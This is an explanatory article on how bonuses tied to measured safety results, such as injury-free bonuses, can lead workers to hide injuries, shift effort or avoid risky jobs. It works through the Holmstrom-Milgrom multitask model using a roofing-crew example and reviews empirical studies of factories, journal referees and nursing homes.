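# How pay tied to measured safety results distorts effort in safety-critical work

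## What safety pay rewards and what it measures

Safety pay is any bonus, penalty or promotion rule that depends on a measure of safety. Companies use it for factory crews and chief executives, health insurers use it for hospitals, and some governments use it for their own officials. The measure is usually a count of harms, such as injuries, deaths or hospital readmissions, and the purpose is to make those harms rarer. Whether it does is disputed, because people can lower a count in several ways, and only some of them make anyone safer.

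A hypothetical employer pays each roofer on a crew of eight a $200 bonus at the end of any month in which nobody on the crew reports an injury. If one roofer reports an injury, all eight lose that month's bonus.

The roofers can protect the bonus by removing hazards, as the employer hoped, such as by replacing the worn ladder and fitting guardrails before anyone goes up. They can also concentrate on the hazards likely to hurt someone this month and neglect those the count will never include, such as dust that damages the lungs over twenty years. This is effort shifting, which means moving time and attention from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones. A roofer who cracks a finger can tape it up and keep quiet. This is report suppression, which means lowering the recorded number of harms by not reporting them, reclassifying them or reporting them late. The crew can also turn down the steep church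 roof, even though somebody has to mend it. This is risk avoidance, which means declining hard or risky work because a bad result would count against the person who does it.

The roofers are fictitious, but their employer's rule is familiar. Insurance Journal quotes a memo from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, that describes a team bonus on almost the same terms.

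### Measured safety and actual safety

Actual safety is the probability and severity of harm. Nobody can observe it directly, so a pay scheme has to reward measured safety instead, which for the roofers is the number of injuries they report in a month. All four responses improve measured safety, and guardrails improve actual safety too. Hiding a finger injury leaves actual safety unchanged or makes it worse, because the finger goes untreated and nobody investigates what broke it. Refusing the church roof protects the crew, but the danger passes to whoever takes the job, or to the people under the roof if nobody does.

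The strength of these temptations depends partly on the bonus rate, which is how much pay changes when the measure changes by one unit. At a rate of $50 per reported injury, each roofer's bonus would fall by as much for the third injury as for the first. The crew in the example instead faces a threshold target, which changes pay only when the measure crosses a set line. Its first reported injury costs the eight members $1,600 in total, and a second costs them nothing more.

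Executive plans often replace the single line with three levels: a threshold below which the company pays nothing, a target, and a maximum. Outsiders can seldom work out the bonus rate from what companies publish. Safety measures usually count as environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures, and the *2024 ESG + Incentives Report* (Borneman, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2024) found that companies fully disclosed all three levels for ESG measures in executive pay in only 18 percent of cases.

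### The injury rate and other measures

The commonest number in American schemes is the recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = (recorded injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the example of a fictitious construction machinery maker with 200 employees that logged 7 injuries and illnesses over 400,000 hours. Its rate is 7 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 3.5. Firms of similar size in the same industry averaged 6.5 in the example, so the firm appears safer than average. If its workers had left another seven cases unreported, the firm would still have recorded 3.5, but its true rate would have been 7.0, which is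 worse than average.

Even when everybody reports honestly, the rate gives the same weight to a case that means a week of lighter duties and to one in which a worker loses a hand. Occupational Health & Safety's *Beyond the Bonus* criticizes injury-based rewards in general for this, and for ignoring the effort that went into avoiding an accident. In small workplaces, a single injury can also change the rate sharply. Eight roofers work about 16,000 hours a year between them, so one injury takes their rate from 0 to 12.5. OSHA (2016) recommends that small establishments pool several years of data for this reason, and describes injury records as only one component of a sound evaluation.

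Injury rates are outcome measures, or lagging indicators, which count harms that have already happened. Activity measures, or leading indicators, count preventive work. WorldatWork, an association for pay specialists, gives the examples of completing safety training, reporting hazards and near misses, and closing corrective actions. It prefers to base pay on activity measures because staff can control whether they do an inspection, whereas an injury is partly bad luck. But these measures still leave a gap between measured and actual safety, because an inspector can tick off forty valves on a checklist without looking at them.

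Safety measures also differ in the kind of harm they cover. Personal safety is protection from frequent, mostly small injuries such as falls and cuts. Process safety means maintaining plant and barriers to prevent rare, large accidents such as explosions. As an outcome measure for process safety, IOGP, the international association of oil and gas producers, counts losses of primary containment, or escapes of material from the pipes and vessels meant to hold it. Activity measures for process safety would include the number of overdue relief valve tests.

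The two kinds of safety can move in opposite directions. Equinor (2026), the Norwegian energy company, reported 2.8 recordable injuries per million hours worked (0.56 per 200,000) over the twelve months to the end of June 2026, up from 2.7 a quarter earlier. It counted five oil and gas leaks over the same twelve months, down from nine. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a bonus based only on the injury rate would have fallen slightly even though there were fewer leaks.

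### The forms of safety pay

The roofers' bonus is the oldest and simplest kind of safety pay, a prize for a period without injuries. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, mentions a manufacturer that gave its workers a luncheon when no one had missed work because of an injury. BP's refinery in Texas City tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and in March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The bonus concerned personal safety and the explosion was a failure of process safety; the coincidence alone does not show that the bonus contributed to the explosion. OSHA (2018) also describes schemes that judge managers by their unit's lack of injuries.

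GAO calls all of these rate-based programmes and distinguishes them from behaviour-based ones, which reward safe conduct regardless of how many injuries occur. The manufacturer with the luncheon also ran a behaviour-based programme, which gave a monthly reward to the worker with the best safety suggestion. Other employers give gift cards to people who point out a hazard.

Safety is normally one item among many in an executive's annual bonus. RTX, an American aerospace and defence company, based 10 percent of its 2021 annual incentive on "Sustainability & Safety", according to Borneman and colleagues. The company did not specify the objectives at the time, so outsiders could not tell how much of the 10 percent depended on injuries. WorldatWork describes the chemical companies Dow and LyondellBasell as combining process safety measures with audit results and completed training. It says health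 and safety "reportedly" carries a weight of about 25 percent in some plans at BASF, another chemical company.

Public bodies have tied hospital funding and officials' careers to safety results. Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65, cuts payments by up to 3 percent to hospitals where too many patients treated for certain conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia, return within 30 days of discharge. In 2004, China's central government gave each province a yearly ceiling on accidental deaths, and exceeding it hurt officials' chances of promotion. Both rules impose penalties, and the hospitals and officials they cover cannot opt out.

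### How common it is

For ordinary workers the best figures come from a survey that GAO ran among American manufacturers in 2010, which makes them sixteen years old. GAO estimated that 25 percent had some safety incentive programme. Rate-based programmes existed at 22 percent (with a margin of roughly four or five points either way) and behaviour-based ones at 14 percent, so something like one manufacturer in nine had both. Size made a large difference:

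| Workers at the site | Rate-based programme | Behaviour-based programme |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 49 | 12% | 7% |
| 50 to 249 | 37% | 22% |
| 250 or more | 45% | 40% |

Nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers with rate-based programmes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries, the same threshold target as the roofers'. Only 23 percent rewarded a reduction in reported injuries. Discipline was far more common than reward, with 69 percent of all manufacturers using demerit systems that punish unsafe acts such as working without protective gear.

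Executive pay is better documented because listed companies must disclose it. Meridian Compensation Partners' *ESG Incentive Practices at S&P 500 Companies* (2024) found that 22 percent of companies in the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, included an employee health and safety measure in the chief executive's incentives, based on filings from April 2023 to April 2024. One of its charts gives 22 percent as a share of only those companies that use some social measure. That would put the share of the whole index nearer 15 percent, though the study's general notes support the higher figure. Borneman and colleagues reported that safety measures became less common over these years as companies dropped the ones they had added for the pandemic.

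Averages across the index don't show how common safety pay is in the industries where people are most likely to die at work. Pearl Meyer (2025), a pay consultancy, found safety measures in the annual incentives of at least about 40 percent of the oil and gas exploration and production firms it followed. For energy and utilities generally, Hodgson and Jones report in *What Companies Reward* that non-financial measures together make up more than a third of the executive's assessment, and that safety is among the most common of these measures. They give no separate weight for safety.

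According to *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies* (Tonello, Hodgson and Jones, 2025), safety tends to have its own target and weight when it appears in executive pay, while companies more often fold emissions targets into a scorecard of several goals. The performance period is usually short, since 85.8 percent of S&P 500 companies with any ESG measure used such measures only in annual bonuses.

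### Safety pay and pay for output

People often confuse the complaint that pay for output encourages workers to take risks with the complaint that safety bonuses encourage them to hide injuries. Suppose the roofers also earn $4 for every square metre they finish, and one of them falls after leaving off his harness because it slows him down. Pay for output encouraged him to take that risk, and a larger safety bonus might have persuaded him to wear the harness. If he instead breaks a finger and hides it to save the crew's $1,600, the safety bonus is at fault.

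Harm from output pay is a reason to weaken that pay or add safety pay beside it, whereas harm from safety pay is a reason to change the measure, lower the bonus rate or drop the scheme. A finding that piece rates cause accidents is therefore no evidence against safety bonuses and, if anything, supports them.

If output pay makes people careless and they report their injuries honestly, the injury rate rises and management can see the problem. But a safety bonus that leads people to hide injuries lowers the recorded rate, so safety appears to have improved.

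Real workplaces usually reward both production and safety. In Pearl Meyer's group of oil and gas producers, the share of firms with production measures in annual incentives rose from 39 to 52 percent over three years, and many of the same firms also pay for safety. WorldatWork warns that people are more tempted to put output before caution when operations are under pressure. Either kind of pay may contribute to an accident at such a firm, so an investigator who blames the safety bonus has to show what people did to improve the safety number.

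### Why an employer would want it

OSHA has worried about these schemes for years, but it still calls incentive programmes "an important tool to promote workplace safety and health". One argument for them is that any employer can say it puts safety first, and paying for safety makes that claim more credible, particularly when the money is part of an executive's bonus. Hodgson and Jones note that a well-defined safety measure in such a bonus can capture something the financial results miss.

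Another reason for safety pay is that workers know about hazards that managers don't, such as a loose rung on a roofer's ladder. An employer may do better to reward the result and let the crew decide how to achieve it than to write a rule for every hazard. It could also pay directly for the information, as the manufacturer with the monthly suggestion prize did.

Some employers have a commercial motive for safety pay, because customers and insurers look at injury rates. Among manufacturers that did contract work, GAO found rate-based programmes at 38 percent of those whose prospective customers had asked for their injury rates, against 13 percent of those whose customers had not asked. This comparison cannot prove that the requests led to the programmes, since bigger firms may be more likely both to get such requests and to have such programmes. But it is consistent with firms wanting low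 reported rates, whether or not they also want to reduce harm.

The economic case for safety pay rests mainly on pay for output. Fitting guardrails might take the roofers half a day, in which they could have covered 100 square metres. At $4 a square metre, they would lose $400, so without a safety bonus their pay gives them a reason to skip the rails. The no-injury bonus gives them a reason to fit them, because a reported injury costs the crew $1,600. Considering only the money, the rails are worth fitting if they cut the chance of a reported injury that month by more than 25 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from guardrails in one month. The roofers also want to avoid getting hurt, so the bonus need not be their only reason to fit the rails. But an employer who wanted the bonus to have more effect would have to raise it, and a larger bonus also gives the man with the broken finger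 a stronger reason not to report it.

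## Why pay for one measured task can reduce effort on another

A safety bonus can do harm even when everybody reports honestly. Suppose the roofers' employer replaces the no-injury bonus with pay for ladder checks, and each roofer logs on his phone only the checks he has done. A roofer who spends more of his morning checking ladders may spend less of it wetting the tiles he cuts. Wetting the tiles keeps dust out of the crew's lungs, but nobody counts how often it's done. If the dust was the greater danger, the crew is worse off, even though the employer's records show an improvement.

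Economists call this the multitask problem, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave it its standard form. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task, so they covered only how hard he would work at it and how much uncertainty in his pay he should bear. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages even though their employers could measure at least some of their work. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Prendergast's (1999) survey of research on incentives in firms reports the general prediction that complex jobs will typically have no explicit performance pay.

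### A roofer with two tasks

Without the bonus, the roofer would still do some ladder checks and some dust control, because he doesn't want to fall or ruin his lungs. He would do each until doing more wasn't worth the trouble. The bonus makes ladder checks worth more to him, so he does more of them. If both tasks draw on the same hours and energy, the extra checks leave him more tired and with less time. Wetting the tiles to control dust then becomes harder, so he does less of it, even though he cares about dust as much as before.

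In symbols, e1 is his effort on ladder checks, e2 is his effort on dust control, and b is the bonus rate for each unit of e1. The number v is the value he puts on a unit of either kind of work for his own reasons. He chooses e1 and e2 to make the following as large as possible:

b·e1 + v·(e1 + e2) − ½(e1² + e2²) − g·e1·e2

The terms with b and v are what he gains. The squared terms are the burden of the work, which grows faster than the effort, so the tenth ladder check is more tiresome than the first. The last term is how the tasks affect each other. Doing more of one makes the other harder when g is positive and easier when g is negative, and has no effect on it when g is zero.

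This is a simple case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. They leave the shape of the cost function open, write t for effort and α for the bonus rate, and count the worker's own satisfaction as a reduction in his costs instead of giving it a separate symbol.

He adds effort to each task until the gain from a little more equals the burden, which gives two equations:

b + v = e1 + g·e2

v = e2 + g·e1

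Solving them gives his choices:

e1 = [v(1 − g) + b] ÷ (1 − g²)

e2 = [v(1 − g) − g·b] ÷ (1 − g²)

The bonus rate enters the second solution with a minus sign whenever g is positive, so paying for ladder checks reduces dust control. Suppose also that a unit of dust control removes three times as much risk as a unit of ladder checks, so that the total reduction in risk is e1 + 3·e2. With v = 1, the results are:

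| Competition (g) | Bonus rate (b) | Ladder checks (e1) | Dust control (e2) | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 9.67 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 11.33 |

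When the tasks compete (g = 0.5), a bonus rate of 1 triples the number the employer watches but reduces actual safety by a quarter. When the tasks don't affect each other, the same bonus increases ladder checks without changing dust control, so the roofer is safer. When doing one task makes the other easier, both increase. This might be true of ladder checks and checks of the anchor points at the top of the same ladder, since the roofer has already made the climb. The three cases start from different levels because a lower g makes the whole job less tiring, so the fair comparison is between bonus rates at the same g.

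The bonus is harmful only if the two tasks compete strongly enough. In this example, each unit added to the bonus rate changes risk reduction by (1 − 3g) ÷ (1 − g²), which is negative only if g exceeds one third. With weaker competition, the roofer still neglects the dust a little, but the extra ladder checks reduce risk by more than that neglect increases it.

At b = 1 the roofer has given up dust control entirely, so a higher rate cannot reduce it further. Risk reduction then starts to rise again, and at a rate of about 1.67 it returns to 2.67, the level he achieved with no bonus. But he now has to do four times as many ladder checks as he did without the bonus, which is exhausting for him and expensive for his employer.

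That recovery is possible only because ladder checks can substitute for dust control in the sum e1 + 3·e2. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider work that is worthless if the unmeasured part is missing. Homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, although lateness is easy to measure and bothers them a lot. Their explanation is that builders would neglect detail to earn the bonus. In their model, the builder cares only about his total hours, not which task he spends them on, so any bonus for speed, however small, takes all his effort away from quality. With a fixed wage, he is willing to divide his time as the client wishes. They prove that the best contract among those that pay a constant rate per unit then contains no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

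### The best bonus rate

The best bonus rate is the one that leaves the most value for employer and worker together, after subtracting the burden of the work and the cost of making pay uncertain. When only one of two tasks has a measure, and the worker does at least some of both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is:

best b = (B1 − B2·C12 ÷ C22) ÷ [1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12² ÷ C22)]

B1 and B2 are the benefits of one more unit of the measured and the unmeasured task. For the roofer, B1 is 1 and B2 is 3. C11 and C22 measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as he does more of it, and both equal 1 here. C12 measures how much a unit of one task adds to the burden of the other, and it equals g.

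The top line is the employer's gain from one more unit of ladder checks minus its loss from the dust control that the roofer drops as a result. The roofer drops C12 ÷ C22 units of dust control for each extra unit of ladder checks, which is half a unit when g = 0.5. The extra unit of ladder checks is worth 1 and the lost half unit of dust control is worth 1.5, so the difference is −0.5.

The denominator accounts for the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. The variance σ² measures how much luck affects the result, and r measures how much the worker minds risk. A bonus rate of b exposes him to risk that he dislikes as much as losing ½·r·b²·σ² in pay, and the employer has to make up for it with a higher base wage or he'll work elsewhere. The last bracket is small when effort responds strongly to pay, which justifies a higher bonus rate. For the roofer, the bracket is 1 − g², or 0.75.

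Putting the roofer's numbers in gives:

best b = (1 − 3g) ÷ [1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²)]

When the tasks compete (g = 0.5), the best bonus rate is −0.5 if there is no luck in the measure and −0.29 if r·σ² is 1. When they don't compete (g = 0), the corresponding rates are 1 and 0.5, so the same employer should pay a substantial bonus.

A negative rate would mean fining the roofer for every ladder check he logs. At −0.5 he would do no ladder checks and put one unit of effort into dust control, which gives a risk reduction of 3.00. This rate is at the edge of the formula's range, and no sensible employer would try it. The roofer could also avoid the fine by doing his checks without logging them. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that when a worker can freely lower his own score, the best rate may be zero, even for a desirable task that the employer can measure perfectly.

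The denominator is never less than 1, so it can shrink the bonus but cannot change its sign. An employer who buys a better app for logging ladder checks reduces σ², but the bonus is still a bad idea if the numerator is negative. A well-known criticism of the model also concerns the denominator. The model predicts that if workers dislike risk, bonuses should be weaker where results depend more on luck, but according to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), empirical research has struggled to confirm this. The denominator may therefore be wrong in practice, but this doesn't affect the explanation for effort shifting, which comes from the numerator and involves neither r nor σ².

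The formula also assumes that nothing else the roofer does earns him a bonus. If he gets $4 for every square metre he covers, that work competes with both ladder checks and dust control. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes two ways to encourage a task that is hard to measure. The employer can pay for it directly, however poor the measure is, or weaken the pay for whatever competes with it. Holmström thinks the push for measurable exploration results was probably one cause of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because people could put off a repair to a backup system at little apparent risk. His reading is plausible, but it interprets a single accident with many suspected causes. It also describes pay for output crowding out safety, which is a reason for safety pay in the same model.

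### Noise and misdirection

A measure can be bad in two ways, and employers often try to fix one problem with the remedy for the other. One is noise, which means that luck moves the number. If injuries occur independently, a roofing crew whose working habits lead to an average of half an injury a year will have no injuries in about 61 percent of years, one in 30 percent, and two or more in 9 percent, even if those habits never change. The count still reflects real risk, because a crew that reduced its risk would have fewer injuries in the long run, and averaging over several years would show the drop.

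A measure misdirects effort when the easiest way to raise it is through work that does little good. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, found that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally fails to produce the best choices, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. A precise measure can therefore still misdirect effort. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, reduced the quality of a measure to two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk.

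A maintenance crew might earn a bonus for each hazard it closes. An hour of quick jobs, such as repainting walkway lines, closes five hazards and removes one unit of risk. An hour on corroded pipework closes one hazard and removes five units. Although luck doesn't affect the count and nobody cheats, the crew earns five times as much in bonuses for an hour of quick jobs as for an hour of the more useful work on the pipework.

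Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, give a compact formula for the best bonus rate in such cases:

best b = (‖f‖ ÷ ‖m‖) × cos θ

Here f lists the value of an hour on each task, (1, 5) for the crew, and m lists how much that hour adds to the measure, (5, 1). The double bars mean the length of each list when it is drawn as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the arrows. Cos θ is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the measure is useless for pay. The crew's two arrows have the same length and are about 67 degrees apart, so the best bonus rate is 0.38.

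Suppose that the burden of each task is half the square of the hours spent on it, that work on one task doesn't add to the burden of the other, and that the crew does nothing unpaid. An employer who could order the work directly would choose one hour of painting and five of pipework, for a benefit of 26, a burden of 13, and a net gain of 13. With the best bonus, the crew does about 1.9 hours of painting and 0.4 of pipework, and the net gain is only 1.9. If the employer raises the rate to 1, the crew spends five hours painting and one on the pipes. The benefit is then 10 and the burden 13, which is worse than having no bonus.

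Without pay, the crew would have done neither the pipework nor the painting, so the bonus led to the wrong mix of work but took no effort away from the pipework. A weak bonus is therefore better than none in this example, whereas in the roofer's case even a tiny bonus did harm, because it displaced dust control he had been doing unpaid. Holmström treats both cases as versions of one general model, and a real scheme can have both problems.

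Misdirection gets worse when the measure also rewards something harmful. If preventing an injury and hiding one improve the recorded rate equally, and hiding one does as much damage as preventing one does good, the angle between the measure and actual safety is 90 degrees and the best bonus rate is zero. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) gives Volkswagen as an example of a harmful action being rewarded. Its staff could meet ambitious American sales targets by improving the cars or by disguising their diesel emissions, and improving the cars was harder. The paper also lists the Texas City refinery explosion among cases of misaligned measures, but does not say what the bonus there led anyone to do. An injury rate is a misaligned measure of explosion risk, because counting injuries more carefully would not make it a better guide to explosions.

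Pooling several years of records, as OSHA advises small employers to do, reduces noise but doesn't correct misdirected effort. If a maintenance crew closes hazards by painting, three years of closed-hazard records would still reflect only how well it paints.

### Where the argument can fail

The ladder bonus did harm because the roofer's tasks competed for his effort, the unmeasured task mattered a great deal, he did some of it without being paid for it, and his employer couldn't measure it well. Each of these claims can be disputed.

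Safety tasks often don't compete for effort as they do in the model. An inspector who walks the site to check ladders will probably notice a blocked fire exit too, and a crew with an idle half hour can check ladders without giving up anything. The lower rows of the table support this objection. Effort shifting depends on the job and the workload, and should appear mainly where people are already short of time. An employer could also give the ladder checks to one person and the dust to another, and Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't. This works less well higher up the organization. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) point out in *Misaligned Agents* that a manager who divides a budget has only one task, which can't be split between two people.

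Unmeasured work can matter more than measured work, because employers tend to measure what they can count, and how easy something is to count has little to do with how dangerous it is. Damage from dust appears so late that an employer can't tell from monthly figures whether wetting the tiles was worthwhile. With g = 0.5, the bonus does harm only if the unmeasured work is more than twice as valuable as the measured work. If dust control were worth the same as ladder checks in the example, the bonus would raise risk reduction from 1.33 to 2.00.

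The argument depends on the assumption that people will work without being paid for it, which may seem naive. If v is zero, the roofer does nothing without a bonus, so a rate of 1 raises risk reduction from 0 to 1. The assumption is easier to defend for safety than for most work, because the roofer is protecting himself and the people next to him. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose more generally that people enjoy working up to a point, and Holmström adds that employees want to impress whoever decides on promotions. That desire can create the same problem by itself, because the boss notices some kinds of work more readily than others.

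Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue that a firm need not weaken bonuses across the board if it hires a manager with the right motives. In their model, the firm does best to hire a manager who cares more than the firm does about whatever is poorly measured, and to tie her pay strongly to the rest. She won't neglect the poorly measured part because she cares about it, and the strong bonus gives her a reason to use what she knows about the business. If safety is what the firm measures badly, this means hiring a safety-minded manager and giving her strong profit incentives but little pay for measured safety.

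The roofer example partly supports hiring people who care more about safety. Suppose the employer finds a man who values dust control at 1.5 instead of 1. With no bonus, he achieves a risk reduction of 4.33, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary roofer. A bonus rate of 0.5 for ladder checks lowers his figure to 4.00, which is still well above the ordinary roofer's. But the bonus lowers the risk reduction by the same 0.33 for both men, because the more devoted roofer starts from a higher level but his tasks still compete for his effort. The employer also has to recognise such people at interview, and applicants for a safety-sensitive job have good reason to sound devoted.

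The premise about measurement is the easiest for an employer to change. If it could count dust control accurately and paid 0.5 for each task, both efforts would rise to 1 and risk reduction to 4.00. Where a task can't be counted accurately, a supervisor may still be able to judge how well it is done. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed that judgement and counting can reinforce each other, so that a more accurate count sometimes makes it sensible to rely more on judgement. They reason that a good count makes the employment relationship more valuable to the firm, which is then less tempted to break its promise of a bonus that no court could enforce.

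A foreman can see whether the roofer is wetting the tiles. He has a harder time judging whether an engineer's caution prevented an explosion that probably would not have happened this year anyway. Judgement therefore helps most with work that is visible but hard to count, and preventing rare accidents remains about as hard to reward as before. When a task has a poor measure, Holmström advises paying something for it but also lowering the rate on competing tasks. If the task has no measure and the tasks compete fully, he advises paying for neither.

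### Pay and intrinsic motivation

A popular explanation for failed bonuses is what economists call the motivation-crowding hypothesis, that paying people for good work weakens their own reasons for doing it. In the example, this would mean that v falls when b rises. The roofer used to check ladders because he cared about his crew. Now that his employer pays him for it, he regards it as piecework and questions why he should wet the tiles without being paid for that too. *On the folly of hoping for A* (Manzoni, 2008) reviews work in economics and psychology and suggests that relying intensely on incentives may be self-fulfilling and so counterproductive. On that view, a company that treats its staff as if they cared only about money may end up with staff who work only for money.

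The multitask argument does not depend on pay corrupting motives. Throughout the table v stays at 1, so the roofer who has abandoned dust control at a bonus rate of 1 cares about dust as much as he did at 0. He stopped because he has no time or energy left for it. Someone who doubts that pay corrupts motives can therefore accept Holmstrom and Milgrom's whole argument, and evidence that motives survived a bonus would not refute it.

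If crowding happens, it adds to the damage. Suppose a bonus rate of 0.5 lowers v from 1 to 0.8. With g = 0.5, risk reduction falls to 1.80 instead of 2.33. The bonus then does harm even where the tasks don't compete. With g = 0, it would have raised risk reduction from 4.00 to 4.50 if v had stayed at 1, but with v at 0.8 risk reduction falls to 3.70.

The two explanations call for different responses. If workers are shifting effort away from dust control to earn the bonus, the employer can hire another roofer so that there is time for both jobs. Cancelling the bonus should also return dust control to its old level. Extra staff won't restore a motive that the bonus has damaged, and cancelling the bonus may not either. Finding that workers do less of the work the bonus doesn't cover after it begins isn't enough to show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether the decline was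 confined to tasks that compete with the bonus task for time, and whether it reversed when the payments stopped.

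## Tests of effort shifting among workers and officials

According to the multitask model, people who earn a bonus for one task do less of another when the two compete for their time. The prediction is hard to test because a researcher has to measure work that the employer doesn't. If workers notice the researcher measuring that work, they may do it more carefully even without a bonus.

Most of the tests concern publicity or pay for output rather than pay for safety. They show whether people neglect unrewarded work, which in some tests is safety work. Only one experiment, with German engineering students at a simulated wastewater plant, paid participants for measured safety.

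### Paid output and secret inspections

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) got round the measurement problem by secretly inspecting factory work. They ran their experiment at five manufacturers of clocks, alarms and GPS devices in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The 126 workers packed products or did simple assembly. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5 percent of the items for quality and kept no record of who had made them.

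According to Hong and colleagues' 2015 draft, after a few hours of normal work the researchers randomly chose half of the workers in each session. They sent these workers a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above normal output. The other workers got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. Each round lasted about a working day, and the bonus was worth about 40 percent of base pay. Inspectors examined everything the workers made, either in a separate room or after the workers had gone home.

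With the bonus, output was 16.2 percent higher than with the encouraging letter alone, and the defect rate was 72.4 percent higher. The result depended heavily on how the factory normally paid its workers:

| Normal pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No statistically significant change |

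Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could, so the bonus could do little to raise their output. If so, these workers may also have been neglecting quality before the experiment began, as the model would predict. The experiment can't settle this, because the factories had chosen their own pay systems and gave their workers different tasks.

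The evidence that quality fell is stronger than the evidence that defects rose by 72.4 percent. On average, workers made 1.2 percent of all possible defects with the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus, an increase of a third that narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance. The 72.4 percent figure comes from a regression that has the advantage of comparing each worker with herself, but it uses the logarithm of the defect rate. Zero has no logarithm, and about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record. An hour with one defect instead of none then counts as an enormous proportional increase. The researchers report that the result holds for other sizes of the added number.

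The employers may still have gained. Suppose a worker makes 100 units an hour, each with at most one defect. At the average rates, the bonus would add about 15.5 good units and 0.66 faulty ones an hour. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer would lose only if one faulty unit did more harm than 20 good ones are worth. A faulty alarm could do that much harm, though a faulty wall clock is unlikely to.

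The experiment also gives some evidence on whether the bonus damaged the workers' motives or only redirected their effort. Half of the workers spent one day with the bonus and then one day without it. On the second day, the quality of their work did not differ significantly from its level before the experiment. Quality therefore seems to have recovered once the bonus ended, as expected if the bonus had only redirected effort. But one day of bonus pay may be too short to change workers' motives.

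### Studies that found no loss of quality

Hong and colleagues review earlier research and describe the evidence as mixed, with trade-offs mostly small or absent. Hossain and List, two of the researchers in Fujian, had already tried an output bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality didn't suffer. In a well-known American case, workers who installed car windshields for a piece rate had to redo faulty installations at their own cost, so they had little to gain from careless work.

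An experiment with referees, the academics who judge articles for a journal, is more revealing because the same people did both visible and anonymous work. The *Journal of Public Economics* paid some referees to meet a deadline, and they became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

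Some results from teaching, the example that worried Holmstrom and Milgrom, are reassuring. Hong and colleagues report that performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the rewarded results without harming the others. Their review also mentions an American scheme that paid for the quality of medical care and had no noticeable effect on rewarded or unrewarded results.

Several of these results fit the idea that people keep up their effort on unrewarded work if someone can trace that work back to them. Hong and colleagues therefore advise employers who can't pay for every part of a job to observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps publicize the results. The advice would help least with preventing rare accidents, where neglect may leave no sign for years.

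### Nursing homes with published and unpublished measures

Publishing only some measures of quality can shift effort without any bonus, because customers may judge a business by the numbers they see. In April 2002, the agency that runs Medicare began publishing selected quality measures for nursing homes in six American states, and it extended the scheme nationwide that November. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published measures improved after the scheme began, while unpublished ones got worse. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, which suggests that they redirected existing staff and money.

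Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, examines the first months in more detail. It covers 5,434 homes officially inspected between January and September 2002. Lu compared inspections before and after April in the six pilot states, and accounted for general trends using the change in other states over the same months. Publication reduced the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6 percent. The share confined to bed also fell. Three other published measures, including the share of residents who needed help with daily activities, showed no significant change.

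Inspectors look at about 190 aspects of a nursing home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Publishing the measures led to 1.2 more citations per inspection on average. The extra citations concerned residents' quality of life and the running of the home. Aspects of care that were closely related to the published measures, but not among them, got no worse. Lu tentatively suggests that some of this care involves the same work as the published measures, and that this benefit offsets the competition for nurses' time. In the model, too, some tasks compete and others help each other.

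Nonprofit homes had fewer citations than commercial ones, but publication changed the results of both groups by about the same amount. If nonprofits do attract people who care more about residents, then, as with the devoted roofer, their commitment raised the general standard of care without preventing the shift in effort.

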